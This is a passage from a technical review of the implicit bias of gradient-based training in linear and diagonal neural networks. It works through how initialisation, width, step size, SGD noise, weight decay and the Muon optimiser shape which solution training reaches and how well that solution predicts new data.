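where g is the gradient with respect to w. Since g is a combination of the training inputs, the part of q outside their span never changes. If the network starts small, that part stays small, so the end point is close to the solution of least Euclidean norm.

A larger start adds a lasting contribution from the initial weights. Lyu and Zhu (2023), in *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent for Rank-1 Linear Neural Network*, prove that if gradient flow fits the data, it reaches the solution that minimises

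(N/(N+1)) · ‖w‖^(1+1/N) − q(0)·w.

At depth 1 this is the squared distance from the starting point, up to constants. Gruber and Avron (2024) point out in *On the Role of Initialization on the Implicit Bias* that a suitable starting point can therefore lead to any chosen solution.

For the opening equation, 2w₁ + w₂ = 2, the minimum-norm solution is (0.8, 0.4). Two balanced starts lead to these end points:

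| Initial product | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (0.40, 1.20) | (0.33, 1.34) | (0.29, 1.43) |
| (0, 0.01) | (0.80, 0.41) | (0.76, 0.48) | (0.72, 0.56) |

For the same initial product, a deeper network ends further from the minimum-norm solution, partly because its individual layers start larger. A product of size 0.01 needs layers of size 0.1 at depth 2 and 0.22 at depth 3. As depth goes to infinity with the initial product fixed, the end point approaches (0, 2), which has the same direction as the starting point, regardless of the starting point's size. Lyu and Zhu suggest that this insensitivity to scale could be a benefit of depth, but it also means that very deep networks need an extremely small initial product to reach the minimum-norm solution.

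Networks started from small Gaussian weights have the same limit, with the probabilities given in Jacot and colleagues' theorem. A network with one unit per hidden layer can represent any linear predictor with one output, so the first passage already ends at a global minimum. The limiting path starts at the origin and stays in the span of the inputs, so it ends at the minimum-norm solution.

In a diagonal network, by contrast, small initial weights lead to the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values, and large initial weights lead to the one with the smallest Euclidean norm. According to *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025), small initial weights lead to sparse coordinates in diagonal networks and low rank in fully connected ones. If the network has only one output, low rank doesn't restrict the predictor.

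Lyu and Zhu trace the difference to the missing connections. They study a network in which every layer except the last is a product u_k v_kᵀ of two trainable vectors. With N layers, it is equivalent to a fully connected network of depth 2N − 1 in which every other hidden layer has a single active unit. Gradient descent preserves this structure in a fully connected network that starts with it, but it does not preserve a diagonal structure. For example, if a two-layer network starts with W₁ = αI and W₂ = (α, α) on the opening equation, the first update adds a multiple of the matrix with both rows equal to (2, 1) to W₁, so the off-diagonal entries become nonzero. Diagonal initial weights are therefore not enough to give a fully connected network the sparse bias of a diagonal network.

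### Width as a substitute for small weights

A two-layer network can also end near the minimum-norm solution because it is wide. *Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Flow on Overparametrized Linear Networks* (Min, Tarmoun and colleagues, 2021) proves this for any number of outputs.

Split the first layer into A + B, where the rows of A lie in the span of the inputs and the rows of B are orthogonal to it. B receives no gradient, so it never changes, and the part of the predictor outside the span is W₂B. Gradient flow gives

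d(W₂B)/dt = −G AᵀB and d(AᵀB)/dt = −Gᵀ W₂B.

If W₂B and AᵀB are both zero at the start, they remain zero, and training ends exactly at the minimum-norm solution. Having only W₂B = 0 at the start is not enough. In a wide Gaussian network, the entries of both matrices are inner products between random h-dimensional vectors. These vectors are nearly orthogonal, so the inner products have size σ²√h.

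For initial weight variances h^(−γ) with ½ < γ ≤ 1, Min and colleagues show that, with high probability, the distance between the trained predictor and the minimum-norm solution is at most of order h^(−(γ−½)). At γ = 1 the bound is 1/√h times a constant that can grow exponentially with the size of the labels. The network must also fit the data quickly enough that the two weight matrices have little time to grow. The infinite-width model in *Infinite-width limit of deep linear neural networks* (2022) has no such error because its predictor starts at zero and converges exponentially fast to the minimum-norm solution.

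### Several outputs and a low-rank hidden layer

Two networks with the same predictor can have very different hidden layers. *On the spectral bias of two-layer linear networks* (Varre, Vladarean and colleagues, 2023) studies an initialisation that makes this difference easy to calculate. The last layer starts at zero, and the columns of the first layer start as orthogonal vectors of length √(2ρ), so the hidden layer must be at least as wide as the input. When it is much wider, the initialisation resembles a Gaussian first layer with a much smaller last layer.

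This start meets both of Min and colleagues' conditions exactly, so the predictor reaches the solution with the smallest Frobenius norm at every scale ρ. Varre and colleagues also find the singular values of the trained first layer. If σ_i is a singular value of the final predictor and there are k outputs, they are

- (√(σ_i² + ρ²) + ρ)^(1/2) for the first k
- √(2ρ) for all the others.

For one output and a predictor of norm 1, these are 1.55 and 1.41 when ρ = 1, so the hidden layer keeps its full rank with nearly equal singular values. When ρ = 10⁻⁴, they are 1.00 and 0.014, so the hidden layer is close to rank one.

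This change cannot occur with a balanced start, because the condition W₁W₁ᵀ = W₂ᵀW₂ keeps the rank of the first layer at or below k at every scale. With the unbalanced start, the trained layers minimise half the sum of their squared weights minus ρ log det(W₁ᵀW₁), among all pairs that fit the data. The second term penalises small singular values in the first layer and disappears as ρ goes to zero.

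Varre and colleagues also trained a network of width 200 on five examples, each with ten inputs and three outputs. When training started from orthogonal weights, the first layer ended with rank ten at ρ = 1 and about rank three at ρ = 10⁻⁴. When it started from Gaussian weights with variance 0.01, only three singular values grew.

### Imbalance, speed and regime

In the scalar model uv, the imbalance d = u² − v² is constant, and Min and colleagues write the relative rate at which the loss falls as

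2√(d² + 4(uv)²).

Two initialisations with the same product, uv = 10⁻⁴, can therefore train at very different speeds. The initial rate is 0.0004 when u = v = 0.01, but it is 2 when u = 1 and v = 10⁻⁴, and in the second case it never falls below 2. For matrices, Min and colleagues prove that enough imbalance guarantees exponential convergence even if the product starts at zero. Gaussian initialisation of a wide network gives an imbalance of at least order h^(1−γ), which does not shrink with width when γ is at most 1.

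The same quantity determines the regime. In the start that Varre and colleagues use, the imbalance is 2ρ in every direction of the hidden layer that training uses. If the inputs are whitened, meaning that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance, a singular value z of the product with target σ obeys

dz/dt = 2√(z² + ρ²) · (σ − z).

If ρ is much larger than the targets, every singular value approaches its target at the same relative rate, close to 2ρ, and the network is in the kernel regime. If ρ is much smaller than the targets, the network learns the largest singular value first, as it does from a small balanced start. Therefore, as in diagonal networks, a small initial product is not enough to put the network in the rich regime.

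Fukumizu solved the balanced two-layer case exactly in 1998. Tarmoun and co-authors, and later Dominé and co-authors in *From Lazy to Rich*, extended the solution to an imbalance proportional to the identity, as Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026) recount in *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*.

### Directions align before the loss falls

Martin and colleagues used this solution to study networks whose hidden layer is narrower than the input. The last layer again starts at zero, and the rows of the first layer start as random orthogonal vectors of length √(2ρ). With whitened inputs, training amounts to factorising the matrix C of correlations between outputs and inputs. If the hidden layer is at least as wide as the input, the singular vectors of the product of the weight matrices match those of C from the start of training, but in a narrower network they have to rotate.

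They rotate while the product is still too small to affect the loss. At that stage the weights obey linear equations,

dW₁/dt = W₂ᵀC and dW₂/dt = CW₁ᵀ,

so a direction with singular value σ grows like e^(σt) in each layer. Changing ρ rescales all the weights together and leaves their directions alone. The time needed for alignment therefore does not depend on ρ, whereas each singular value becomes visible only at the time found earlier for two factors,

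log(1/ρ) / (2σ).

This separation is called silent alignment. With singular values 3 and 1 and ρ = 10⁻⁶, as in the earlier two-factor example, the larger one becomes visible at about time 2.3. Martin and colleagues show that the squared error in the leading direction shrinks at least as fast as e^(−2(σ₁−σ₂)t), up to a constant. This factor is about 10⁻⁴ by time 2.3, so the direction is nearly correct before the loss falls noticeably.

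At time s · log(1/ρ), in the limit of small ρ, the product equals C with every singular value below 1/(2s) removed, provided the hidden layer is wide enough to represent the remaining ones. In a network of fixed size, this gives the familiar sequence of plateaus and jumps. Martin and colleagues then let the input, hidden and output dimensions grow in proportion, along with the number of nonzero singular values of C, before taking ρ to zero. The singular values form a continuous range, and the jumps merge into a front that moves smoothly from the largest values to smaller ones. The excess loss is half the sum of the squares of the singular values that the front has not reached.

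Alignment can also be slower in high dimensions, because neighbouring singular values may be arbitrarily close. If the hidden layer is too narrow to learn all of C, the squared error in the learned subspace falls only as 1/t, assuming there are singular values on both sides of the cut-off. If the layer is wide enough, the error falls exponentially, at a rate set by the smallest nonzero singular value.

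Martin and colleagues used ρ = 10⁻⁴⁰ to compare this front with simulations in 500 dimensions. They expect early alignment without whitened inputs too, because correlations between inputs have little effect while the weights are small. However, their proof requires whitening. It also requires the special initialisation, so it does not cover a network with Gaussian weights in both layers.

### Random weights and random data together

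*Deep Linear Network Training Dynamics from Random Initialization* (Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2025) analyses networks with Gaussian initial weights in every layer, without assuming balanced weights or whitened training data. The networks have one output and any fixed depth. The inputs are Gaussian, and the labels come from a linear rule with noise. The width, number of examples and input dimension go to infinity at fixed ratios.

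In this limit, random fluctuations average out, and a closed set of equations predicts the training and test losses at every step. The equations track how the signals in each layer correlate across training steps and respond to small disturbances at earlier steps. The test loss splits into three parts: one that would remain after averaging over many networks and datasets, one due to limited width, and one due to limited data.

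The width-related part contains the factor 1/(νγ₀²), where ν is the ratio of width to input dimension and γ₀ controls how much the hidden layers change. In the mean-field scaling (γ = 1 in Jacot and colleagues' notation), γ₀ stays constant and the factor falls as the network widens. Wider networks then train faster, and the best learning rate stays nearly the same. In the kernel scaling, γ₀ shrinks like 1/√ν, so the factor does not fall. Wider networks can train more slowly, and their best learning rate increases with width.

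Bordelon and Pehlevan extend the equations to residual networks, in which each layer adds a correction to its input. The equations have a limit at infinite depth when the corrections are scaled by one over the square root of the depth. But the number of training steps stays fixed as the dimensions grow, so the theory describes loss curves over a finite stretch of training and does not cover the waits near saddle points, which grow longer as the initial weights go to zero.

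## Large steps, gradient noise and other optimisers

Most of the theorems so far concern gradient flow. Practical training takes finite steps, estimates each gradient from a few examples, often includes weight decay, and may use an optimiser such as Muon. Each of these differences can change which solution training reaches.

### Step size and curvature

Take the scalar model w = uv, trained to make w equal to 1, and let r = uv − 1. One step of gradient descent of size η replaces u with u − ηrv and v with v − ηru. Multiplying the new weights gives the new residual,

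r · (1 − η(u² + v²) + η² r uv).

Near a solution the last term is negligible, so the residual shrinks only if u² + v² is below 2/η. At a solution, u² + v² is the curvature of the loss, meaning the largest eigenvalue of its matrix of second derivatives. This sum equals 2 + (u − v)², so the flattest solutions are the balanced ones, with u = v. Larger steps rule out more of the unbalanced solutions.

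Finite steps also reduce the imbalance u² − v² during training. Gradient flow conserves this quantity, but each finite step multiplies it by 1 − η²r². The next table shows where training ends when it starts from u = 3 and v = 0.

| Step size η | Limit 2/η | End point (u, v) | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow | None | (3.02, 0.33) | 9.22 |
| 0.1 | 20 | (3.00, 0.33) | 9.13 |
| 0.2 | 10 | (2.87, 0.35) | 8.38 |
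| 0.25 | 8 | (2.34, 0.43) | 5.65 |
| 0.3 | 6.7 | (1.45, 0.69) | 2.58 |

Every row represents the same predictor, w = 1. The step size changes only how the two layers share it.

Beneventano and Woodworth (2025), in *Gradient Descent Converges Linearly to Flatter Minima than Gradient Flow*, analyse this model with any number of hidden units. For the starting point in the table, they guarantee exponential convergence at step sizes below 0.217. Training multiplies the imbalance by about exp(−η²Σr²), where the sum runs over all steps. A run that converges slowly has a larger sum and so ends at a flatter solution. However, the imbalance reaches zero only if η|r| is exactly 1 at some step.

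In *Learning Dynamics of Deep Linear Networks Beyond the Edge of Stability*, Ghosh, Kwon and colleagues (2025) study training when even the flattest solution is too sharp for the step size. Their model is a product of N square layers fitted to a complete target matrix. The flattest solution is again balanced, and its curvature is Nσ₁^(2−2/N), where σ₁ is the target's largest singular value. For σ₁ = 10, the largest stable step size is 0.1 at depth 2 and 0.031 at depth 3.

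Training does not always diverge slightly above this limit. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the largest singular values of the product can alternate between one value above the target and one below it, while the others converge. With targets 10, 9.5 and 9 at depth 3, the first singular value oscillates at step sizes above 0.031, the second also oscillates above 0.033, and the third above 0.036. Still larger steps double the period repeatedly and then lead to chaos.

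The gap between the layers' singular values shrinks towards zero while the oscillation lasts. Ghosh and colleagues therefore suggest using a large step to reach a flat region, then a smaller one to settle there. Their analysis assumes that the singular vectors have already aligned with the target's, as they do when the last layer starts at zero and the others start at a small multiple of the identity.

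### When the flatter solution is less sparse

If the data leave several predictors open, the curvature limit can also affect the choice between them. Sanyal, Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *Mind the Drift*, give an example for a two-layer diagonal network with the equations

√2 w₁ + w₃ = B and √2 w₂ + w₃ = B.

The sparse solution is (0, 0, B), and a denser one is (B/√2, B/√2, 0). If the layers are balanced and the loss is the mean of the two half-squared errors, the sparse solution has curvature 2B and the denser one has curvature √2·B, so the sparse solution is sharper.

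For B = 3.1, these curvatures are 6.2 and 4.4. A step size of 0.3 allows curvature up to 6.7, so both solutions are stable. A step size of 0.4 allows only 5, which makes the sparse solution unstable. A solution with w₁ = w₂ is then stable only if w₃ is at most about 1.05. In Sanyal and colleagues' simulations, the run with step size 0.3 ended close to the sparse solution, while the run with 0.4 oscillated and ended at a denser one.

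An earlier theorem describes how the path leads to such end points. In a diagonal network with w_i = u_i v_i, each step multiplies u_i² − v_i² by 1 − η²g_i², where g_i is the gradient with respect to w_i. This repeats the scalar calculation for each coordinate. Even, Pesme and colleagues (2023) proved in *(S)GD over Diagonal Linear Networks* that training ends approximately where gradient flow would end if each coordinate started from a correspondingly smaller scale. They call the reduction in log α² the gain, which is roughly η²Σg_i² for coordinate i. When α is small, training minimises a weighted sum of absolute values, with the weight on |w_i| proportional to the sum of log(1/α²) and the gain of coordinate i.

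An equal gain in every coordinate therefore acts like a smaller initialisation and makes the solution sparser, whereas an unequal gain penalises some coordinates more than others. If the inputs are Gaussian and the true predictor is sparse, the first full-batch gradient is large mainly on the coordinates that the true predictor uses, so the gain penalises the coordinates that training should find. Gradients from single examples have nearly the same expected square in every coordinate, so they make the gain nearly equal across coordinates.

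Even and colleagues tested this on 20 examples with 30 inputs each and a true predictor with three nonzero coordinates. Larger steps improved the solutions of stochastic gradient descent (SGD) but worsened those of full-batch gradient descent. Both effects were strongest just below the step size at which training diverged. For Gaussian inputs, the total gain grows in proportion to the step size divided by the batch size.

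The exact formula also contains a shift in the starting point, which Even and colleagues showed to be negligible at moderate step sizes. Sanyal and colleagues, who call the effect of this shift the drift, found that it matters at larger step sizes. Each step adds about ⅔η³g_i³ to the drift, which has the same sign as the gradient, unlike the step's contribution to the gain. Early in training, the gradients keep their signs and the drift builds up, which can favour the coordinates that are already growing. Once training oscillates, successive contributions to the drift nearly cancel while the gain continues to grow. In the example, the drift offset much of the gain at step size 0.3 but not at 0.4.

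Sanyal and colleagues then changed the update so that coordinates with larger gradients receive less gain. In a test with 48 examples, 768 inputs and a true predictor with four nonzero coordinates, the modified update came much closer to that predictor than gradient descent or SGD with batches of 12. Small batches are therefore not always enough to recover a sparse solution at large step sizes.

### Noise that scales with the weights

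SGD also changes the bias at small step sizes, because its noise scales with the size of the weights. Suppose a weight grows by 10% five hundred times and shrinks by 10% five hundred times. Each pair of changes multiplies it by 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99, so it ends at 0.7% of its original size. The gradient restores the weight if it is needed to fit the data; otherwise the weight stays small. Noise of a fixed size would instead keep pushing an unneeded weight away from zero.

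In the diagonal model w_i = u_i² − v_i², an update on one example multiplies u_i by 1 − δ and v_i by 1 + δ, where δ is proportional to the residual and to the example's i-th input. Gradient flow keeps the product u_i v_i at α², but this update shrinks it by multiplying it by 1 − δ².

Pesme, Pillaud-Vivien and Flammarion (2021), in *Implicit Bias of SGD for Diagonal Linear Networks*, proved the consequence for a continuous-time model of SGD. With high probability, and for a small enough step size, training reaches the solution that gradient flow would reach from a smaller initialisation. The initial scale of coordinate i shrinks by the factor

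exp(−2η · m_i · ∫ loss dt),

where m_i is the mean square of input i. Slower convergence increases the integral and makes the solution sparser, at the price of longer training.

Pesme and colleagues checked this with 40 examples with 100 inputs each and a true predictor with five nonzero coordinates. They measured the loss during an SGD run, calculated the smaller initialisation from the formula, and ran full-batch gradient descent from it. The two runs reached nearly the same solution. The proof depends on the noise staying in the span of the training inputs once the weights have been transformed, which would not happen if the noise were equal in all directions.

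This gradient noise disappears once the model fits every example. Adding random errors to the labels at each step maintains the noise, which shrinks the effective initialisation further. According to Pesme and colleagues, too much label noise can greatly slow or prevent convergence.

### Label noise in fully connected networks

Label noise has a similar effect on a wide two-layer network that starts in the kernel regime. Let w_i be the input weights of hidden unit i and a_i its output weight. For a network with one output, a step on example x with residual r changes ‖w_i‖² − a_i² by

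η²r² (a_i²‖x‖² − (w_i·x)²).

In *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) start with output weights much smaller than the input weights, so this change is usually negative. The label noise makes each hidden unit's output weight a_i oscillate, and the oscillation shrinks its input weights w_i. They prove that every hidden unit leaves the kernel regime after a number of steps proportional to √(log h)/(σ²η²√h), where h is the width, σ² is the variance of the label noise and η is the step size. In a second phase, the hidden units align with the true predictor. The theorem requires a very small step size and a true predictor whose norm is at most h^(−1/4).

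Many researchers describe such effects as a bias of SGD toward flat solutions. Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, argue that the bias is toward solutions where the gradient fluctuates least. They assume that SGD with a small step size η minimises the training loss plus η/4 times the mean squared norm of the mini-batch gradient. They solve this minimisation problem exactly for deep linear networks with noisy labels.

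With two layers, the comparison is short. Let Σ_x and Σ_ε be the covariances of the inputs and of the label noise, and let k be the number of outputs. At a solution, the mean squared gradient of a single example is

Tr(Σ_ε) · Tr(W₁Σ_xW₁ᵀ) + Tr(Σ_x) · Tr(W₂ᵀΣ_εW₂),

while the trace of the matrix of second derivatives, which Xu and colleagues use to measure sharpness, is

k · Tr(W₁Σ_xW₁ᵀ) + Tr(Σ_x) · ‖W₂‖_F².

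If every output has independent noise of variance σ², the first expression is σ² times the second, so minimising the fluctuation also minimises the sharpness. But if one output has very little noise, large weights leading to that output barely increase the fluctuation, while still counting fully towards the sharpness.

For two uncorrelated inputs of variance 1 and a target equal to the identity matrix, the smallest possible trace is 8. The formula of Xu and colleagues gives these values for the solution that SGD selects:

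- noise variances 1 and 1: 8
- noise variances 1 and 0.01: 18.7
- noise variances 1 and 0.0001: 146

This is consistent with the result of Zhang and colleagues, because a network with one output has only one noise variance, so label noise favours a small trace. Label noise also favours a small trace in a diagonal network, where the trace at a balanced solution is a weighted sum of the |w_i|. In the example with three coordinates, the trace is 2B for the sparse solution and 2.83B for the denser one, but the largest eigenvalue is smaller for the denser one. Large full-batch steps limit the largest eigenvalue, while label noise lowers the trace, so they can favour different predictors even though both can lead to flatter solutions.

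A third 2026 paper, *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (Corlouer, Semler and colleagues), finds that noise matters less. It follows the singular values of the product of the layers when every batch contains fresh examples, assuming balanced layers whose singular vectors match the target's. Under a continuous-time model of SGD, the noise along each component peaks before the network has fully learned that component and then fades. In the experiments, the network still learned the components from largest to smallest, but each took longer than under gradient descent. Each component settles at the same value as under gradient flow, or keeps fluctuating around it if the labels are noisy.

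Corlouer and colleagues' results differ from those of Pesme and colleagues largely because the tasks differ. Corlouer and colleagues train on fresh examples, which determine the whole target matrix, so all solutions have the same product and noise cannot change which product training selects. In the diagonal experiments, infinitely many predictors fit the examples. Corlouer and colleagues' results are also compatible with those of Zhang and colleagues, which concern the hidden layer, because that layer can change without changing the predictor.

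### Weight decay and one-way jumps

When weight decay adds λ times the sum of squared weights to the loss, networks of depth N ≥ 3 can have local minima of several ranks, because the resulting penalty on the product matrix's singular values, Σσ^(2/N), is nonconvex. Gradient descent can get stuck at a minimum whose rank is higher than needed to fit the data. Wang and Jacot (2023), in *Implicit bias of SGD in L2-regularized linear DNNs*, showed that SGD can jump from such a minimum to one of lower rank but cannot jump back.

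The return is impossible because small singular values respond weakly to the data. If a component has singular value s in each of the N balanced layers, the data make s grow at a rate of at most g · s^(N−1), where g measures the component's alignment with the gradient. Weight decay shrinks s at rate 2λs. At depth 3 or more, decay exceeds growth whenever s^(N−2) is below 2λ/g. With N = 3, λ = 0.1 and g = 1, a component vanishes once s falls below 0.2, which is a singular value of 0.008 in the product of the layers. At depth 2, both rates are proportional to s, so there is no such threshold.

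Wang and Jacot define a region around the minima of rank at most r and prove that, for small enough λ and step size, SGD never leaves it once inside. They also prove that, for every r ≥ 1, SGD eventually enters the region from any starting point. This second proof relies on the chance that SGD draws all its observed entries from the same r columns for long enough that weight decay shrinks the other columns almost to zero.

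This particular event is extremely rare. For a d × d matrix, the bound on its probability is (r/d)^T, where T is of order 1/(λη). With d = 2, r = 1, λ = 0.1 and η = 0.2, the bound is roughly 10⁻¹⁵, ignoring constants and logarithms. Jumps were much more frequent in the experiments, so other sequences of examples must also cause them.

Wang and Jacot used a 2 × 2 matrix with ones on the diagonal, 0.25 in the lower left corner and the upper right entry missing. The matrix has rank one only if the missing entry is 4. A depth-3 network trained with the values of λ and η above jumped to rank one after about 2,000 steps. They branched off runs at different times and continued them with much smaller λ and η to fit the data. Runs that branched off before the jump ended at rank two, and those that branched off later recovered the missing entry. When they replaced 0.25 with 0.1, none of five depth-3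 networks jumped in the first 5,000 steps, but all five depth-4 networks did.

The theorem assumes that SGD draws each entry independently. Ordinary training goes through a shuffled dataset, so a jump would have to happen within one pass, which may be impossible. Training for too long is also harmful, because the rank eventually falls to one or below even if fitting the data requires a higher rank. Wang and Jacot point out that the usual approximation of SGD by gradient descent with Gaussian noise doesn't capture these one-way jumps, since it always leaves some probability of jumping back.

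### Muon and the order of learning

Spectral descent, the idealised form of Muon, sets every nonzero singular value of each layer's gradient to 1. This removes the differences in speed that make gradient descent learn one component at a time. If a component has singular value s in each of two balanced layers and a target μ for the product s², gradient flow gives ds/dt = s(μ − s²), but spectral descent gives ds/dt = 1 until s² reaches μ. All components grow at the same rate, and each reaches its target after a time of about √μ. With targets 3 and 1, the components finish at times of about 1.73 and 1, so the smaller one finishes first. Shrinking the initial weights no longer creates a long period of slow growth near zero.

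Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, explain Muon's speed in deep linear networks this way and examine its drawbacks. They trained a linear network with seven kinds of input and seven kinds of output, all sharing one hidden layer. The same simple rule connected every input to every output, but training included only 14 of the 49 input-output combinations. SGD found a hidden layer of approximate rank 4, the dimension of the rule, and gave correct outputs for the unseen combinations. Spectral descent fitted the training combinations equally well, but its hidden layer had a much higher effective rank and its outputs for unseen combinations were poor.

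Gradient noise can restore the order of learning. Jacobs and Burkholz (2026), in *From Parallel to Sequential*, average the spectral update over Gaussian gradient noise. Without noise, the update for a component with gradient a depends only on the sign of a. With noise of standard deviation τ, the average update is erf(a/(τ√2)), or about 0.8a/τ when the noise is much larger than the gradient. For example, when τ = 10, gradients of 3 and 1 give average updates of 0.24 and 0.08, so the component with the larger gradient again moves three times as fast.

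After a change of time scale, a singular value w of the product then obeys

dw/dt = w^(1−1/N) (μ − w).

Gradient flow has the exponent 2 − 2/N instead, so the noisy version separates the components less. The next table shows how far a component with target 1 has grown by the time a component with target 3 is half learned. Both start at 10⁻⁶.

| Method | Size of the smaller component |
|---|---|
| Gradient flow, depth 2 | 0.0001 |
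| Spectral descent without noise, depth 2 | 1 |
| Spectral descent with large noise, depth 2 | 0.22 |
| Spectral descent with large noise, depth 3 | 0.09 |

As depth goes to infinity, the noisy equation approaches that of gradient flow at depth 2.

The derivation assumes uncorrelated inputs of equal variance, aligned and balanced layers, and independent noise whose variance is proportional to the loss. In simulations with real mini-batches, the components separated more clearly than the formula predicts. Jacobs and Burkholz suggest this is because mini-batch noise has low rank, which their model ignores. Smaller batches also gave representations of lower effective rank in vision transformers and language models. But Dragutinović and colleagues' experiment also used mini-batches, and spectral descent still failed to find the shared structure. Small batches help only if their noise is large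 relative to the gradient.

Restoring the order of learning only partly restores the bias of gradient descent. Jacobs and Burkholz show that, in a diagonal network with N layers and a very small initialisation, the noisy version minimises Σ|w_i|^(1+1/N), whereas gradient flow minimises Σ|w_i|. On the opening equation, 2w₁ + w₂ = 2, the noisy version at depth 2 reaches (0.89, 0.22), about halfway between the sparse solution (1, 0) and the dense solution (0.8, 0.4).

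## What the bias does to test error

The solution that implicit bias selects predicts new examples well only if it is close to the target, the rule that produced the labels.

For the opening equation, 2w₁ + w₂ = 2, a diagonal network with small initial weights reaches the sparse solution (1, 0), and a fully connected network reaches the dense solution (0.8, 0.4). If the test inputs have independent coordinates with variance 1, the expected squared error is the squared distance between the learned weights and the true weights. Every target in the next table fits the training example.

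| True weights | Error of (1, 0) | Error of (0.8, 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0.20 |
| (0.8, 0.4) | 0.20 | 0 |
| (0.5, 1) | 1.25 | 0.45 |
| (0, 2) | 5.00 | 3.20 |

The target (0, 2) is as sparse as (1, 0), but the sparse solution has its largest error on (0, 2) because it puts all the weight on the wrong input. A bias toward sparse solutions therefore helps only when the target is sparse and there is enough data to identify which inputs matter.

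### Single-spike and flat targets

Zhang and Louis measured how much data that takes for diagonal networks with 50,000 inputs. Their single-spike target has one nonzero weight, and their flat target spreads the same Euclidean norm equally over 50 inputs. The label noise has standard deviation 0.1. They trained from three initialisation scales α, chosen so that the bias resembles minimising Σ|w_i|^p with p = 1.1, 1.5 and 1.9.

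Their theory covers the exact minimisers of that sum. With n examples, the correlation between the labels and an input with true weight w*_i grows like n·w*_i, while the correlation between the labels and an unused input is noise of order √n. The minimiser sets each weight roughly in proportion to its input's correlation with the labels, raised to the power 1/(p − 1).

With 1,000 examples, the single spike's correlation is about 32 times that of a typical unused input. Raising this ratio to the power 1/(p − 1) gives the ratio of their weights, which is about 10¹⁵ at p = 1.1 and 1,000 at p = 1.5, but only 46 at p = 1.9. Because there are almost 50,000 unused inputs, they still hold most of the solution's norm at p = 1.9. For the flat target, the ratio of correlations is only 4.5.

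The solution therefore changes character at a certain number of examples, when the inputs that the target uses begin to outweigh the others. Ignoring constants, the formula gives these values:

| α | Matching p | Single-spike target | Flat target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00102 | 1.1 | 7 | 180 |
| 0.0664 | 1.5 | 1,400 | 5,100 |
| 0.229 | 1.9 | 29,000 | 35,000 |

The trained networks followed this pattern. On the single-spike target, with the smallest α, the solution's norms soon levelled off as the number of examples grew. With the largest α, they kept growing roughly like √n because the solution remained spread over unused inputs. On the flat target, the change came at larger sample sizes.

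With a strong sparse bias, adding training data can also raise test error before lowering it. Zhang and Louis computed exact minimisers for targets spread over 500 and 5,000 inputs. At p = 1.1, test error rose and then fell as the number of examples grew, most clearly for 5,000 inputs. At p = 1.5 and 1.9, it fell steadily.

The learning rate also matters when the labels are noisy. When Zhang and Louis trained from the smallest α on the single-spike target, larger learning rates moved the change to larger sample sizes. With a noise level of 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.1, the norm grew over the whole range they tested. Without noise, the learning rate made almost no difference. They suggest that noise and finite steps together act like a temperature that spreads weight over unused inputs, but they have no theorem for this.

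### Fitting noise without harm

A model that reaches zero training error on noisy labels has fitted the noise as well as the target. This overfitting is called benign if the excess test error (the error beyond that of the best linear rule) still goes to zero as the number of examples grows.

A minimum-norm linear model can fit a wrong label with little effect on new predictions. Let a single training input have one coordinate equal to 1 and 10,000 more equal to ±0.1, so that its squared norm is 101. If its label is wrong by 1, the minimum-norm solution fits the error by adding 1/101 of the input to the weights. On a new input of the same kind with fresh random signs, the first coordinate shifts the prediction by about 0.01. The other 10,000 coordinates account for most of the fitted error, but their contributions largely cancel on the new input and together add a random error of about the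 same size.

The 10,000 small coordinates absorb signal in the same way. If the true rule gives the first coordinate a weight of 1, fitting a single correct label gives it a weight of only 1/101. Benign overfitting therefore requires enough examples to outweigh the total variance of the small coordinates, but far fewer examples than small coordinates.

Chatterji and Long (2023) proved in *Deep Linear Networks can Benignly Overfit when Shallow Ones Do* that deep linear networks trained by gradient flow on squared error can also fit noisy training data and still have low test error. Their proof splits the trained predictor into the minimum-norm solution and a vector z orthogonal to every training input. Depth and initialisation can change only z, so the minimum-norm part contributes the same error from noise at every depth.

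To bound z, Chatterji and Long use the part of the first layer orthogonal to the training inputs, which never changes. Their theorem has four main conditions:

- There are more inputs than examples, and the inputs and the noise have light tails, as Gaussian variables do.
- The middle layers start at the identity. The first and last layers start with random Gaussian weights at scales α and β, where α is at most 1 and β exceeds a threshold that grows with depth.
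- The hidden layers are at least a constant times as wide as the number of inputs and outputs combined.
- The number of examples exceeds a constant times the number of high-variance directions, and a constant times the total variance divided by the largest variance.

The bound on the extra error from z is proportional to α². If the first layer starts at zero, the network has the same error bound as the minimum-norm solution.

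For data with k directions of variance 1 and d − k directions of variance ε, the excess error is at most of order

εd/n + k/n + n/d

when α is small enough, treating the number of outputs and the size of the target as fixed and ignoring logarithms. With k = 5, d = n² and ε = 1/n², the three terms are 0.01, 0.05 and 0.01 for 100 examples, and a tenth of that for 1,000.

Depth brings no improvement in these results. As depth increases, the noise term stays the same and the bound on the error from z grows. Chatterji and Long conclude that a deep linear network can do better than the minimum-norm solution only if its initial predictor resembles the target, which is rare with random initialisation.

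In an experiment with three-layer linear networks trained on 100 examples with three outputs and noise of variance 1, the excess error grew with the initialisation scale of either the first or the last layer. When either scale approached zero, the trained predictor approached the minimum-norm solution, but the theorem explains this only for the first layer. In three-layer ReLU networks, the error also grew with the first layer's scale, but the last layer's scale had little effect.

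In a diagonal network, z does not vanish as the initial weights shrink. For the opening equation, the sparse solution (1, 0) is the minimum-norm solution (0.8, 0.4) plus z = (0.2, −0.4). With noisy labels, z depends on the noise, because the sparse solution fits the errors with a few large weights instead of spreading them across many weights. Chatterji and Long cite lower bounds showing that sparse solutions can have exponentially larger excess error than dense ones. The bias that recovers a sparse target from clean labels can therefore increase test error when the labels are noisy.

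### Drawing weights until some fit

Low test error need not come from gradient descent. According to the volume hypothesis, most weight settings that fit the training data also predict well, so any method that finds a fit without seeking a bad one should achieve low test error. The most direct test is to draw random weights repeatedly until some fit the data.

Earlier experiments on nonlinear networks gave conflicting results. Chiang and co-authors found that guessing did about as well as gradient descent. Peleg and Hein found confounding factors in that comparison, and in their own experiments guessing did worse, especially in wide networks.

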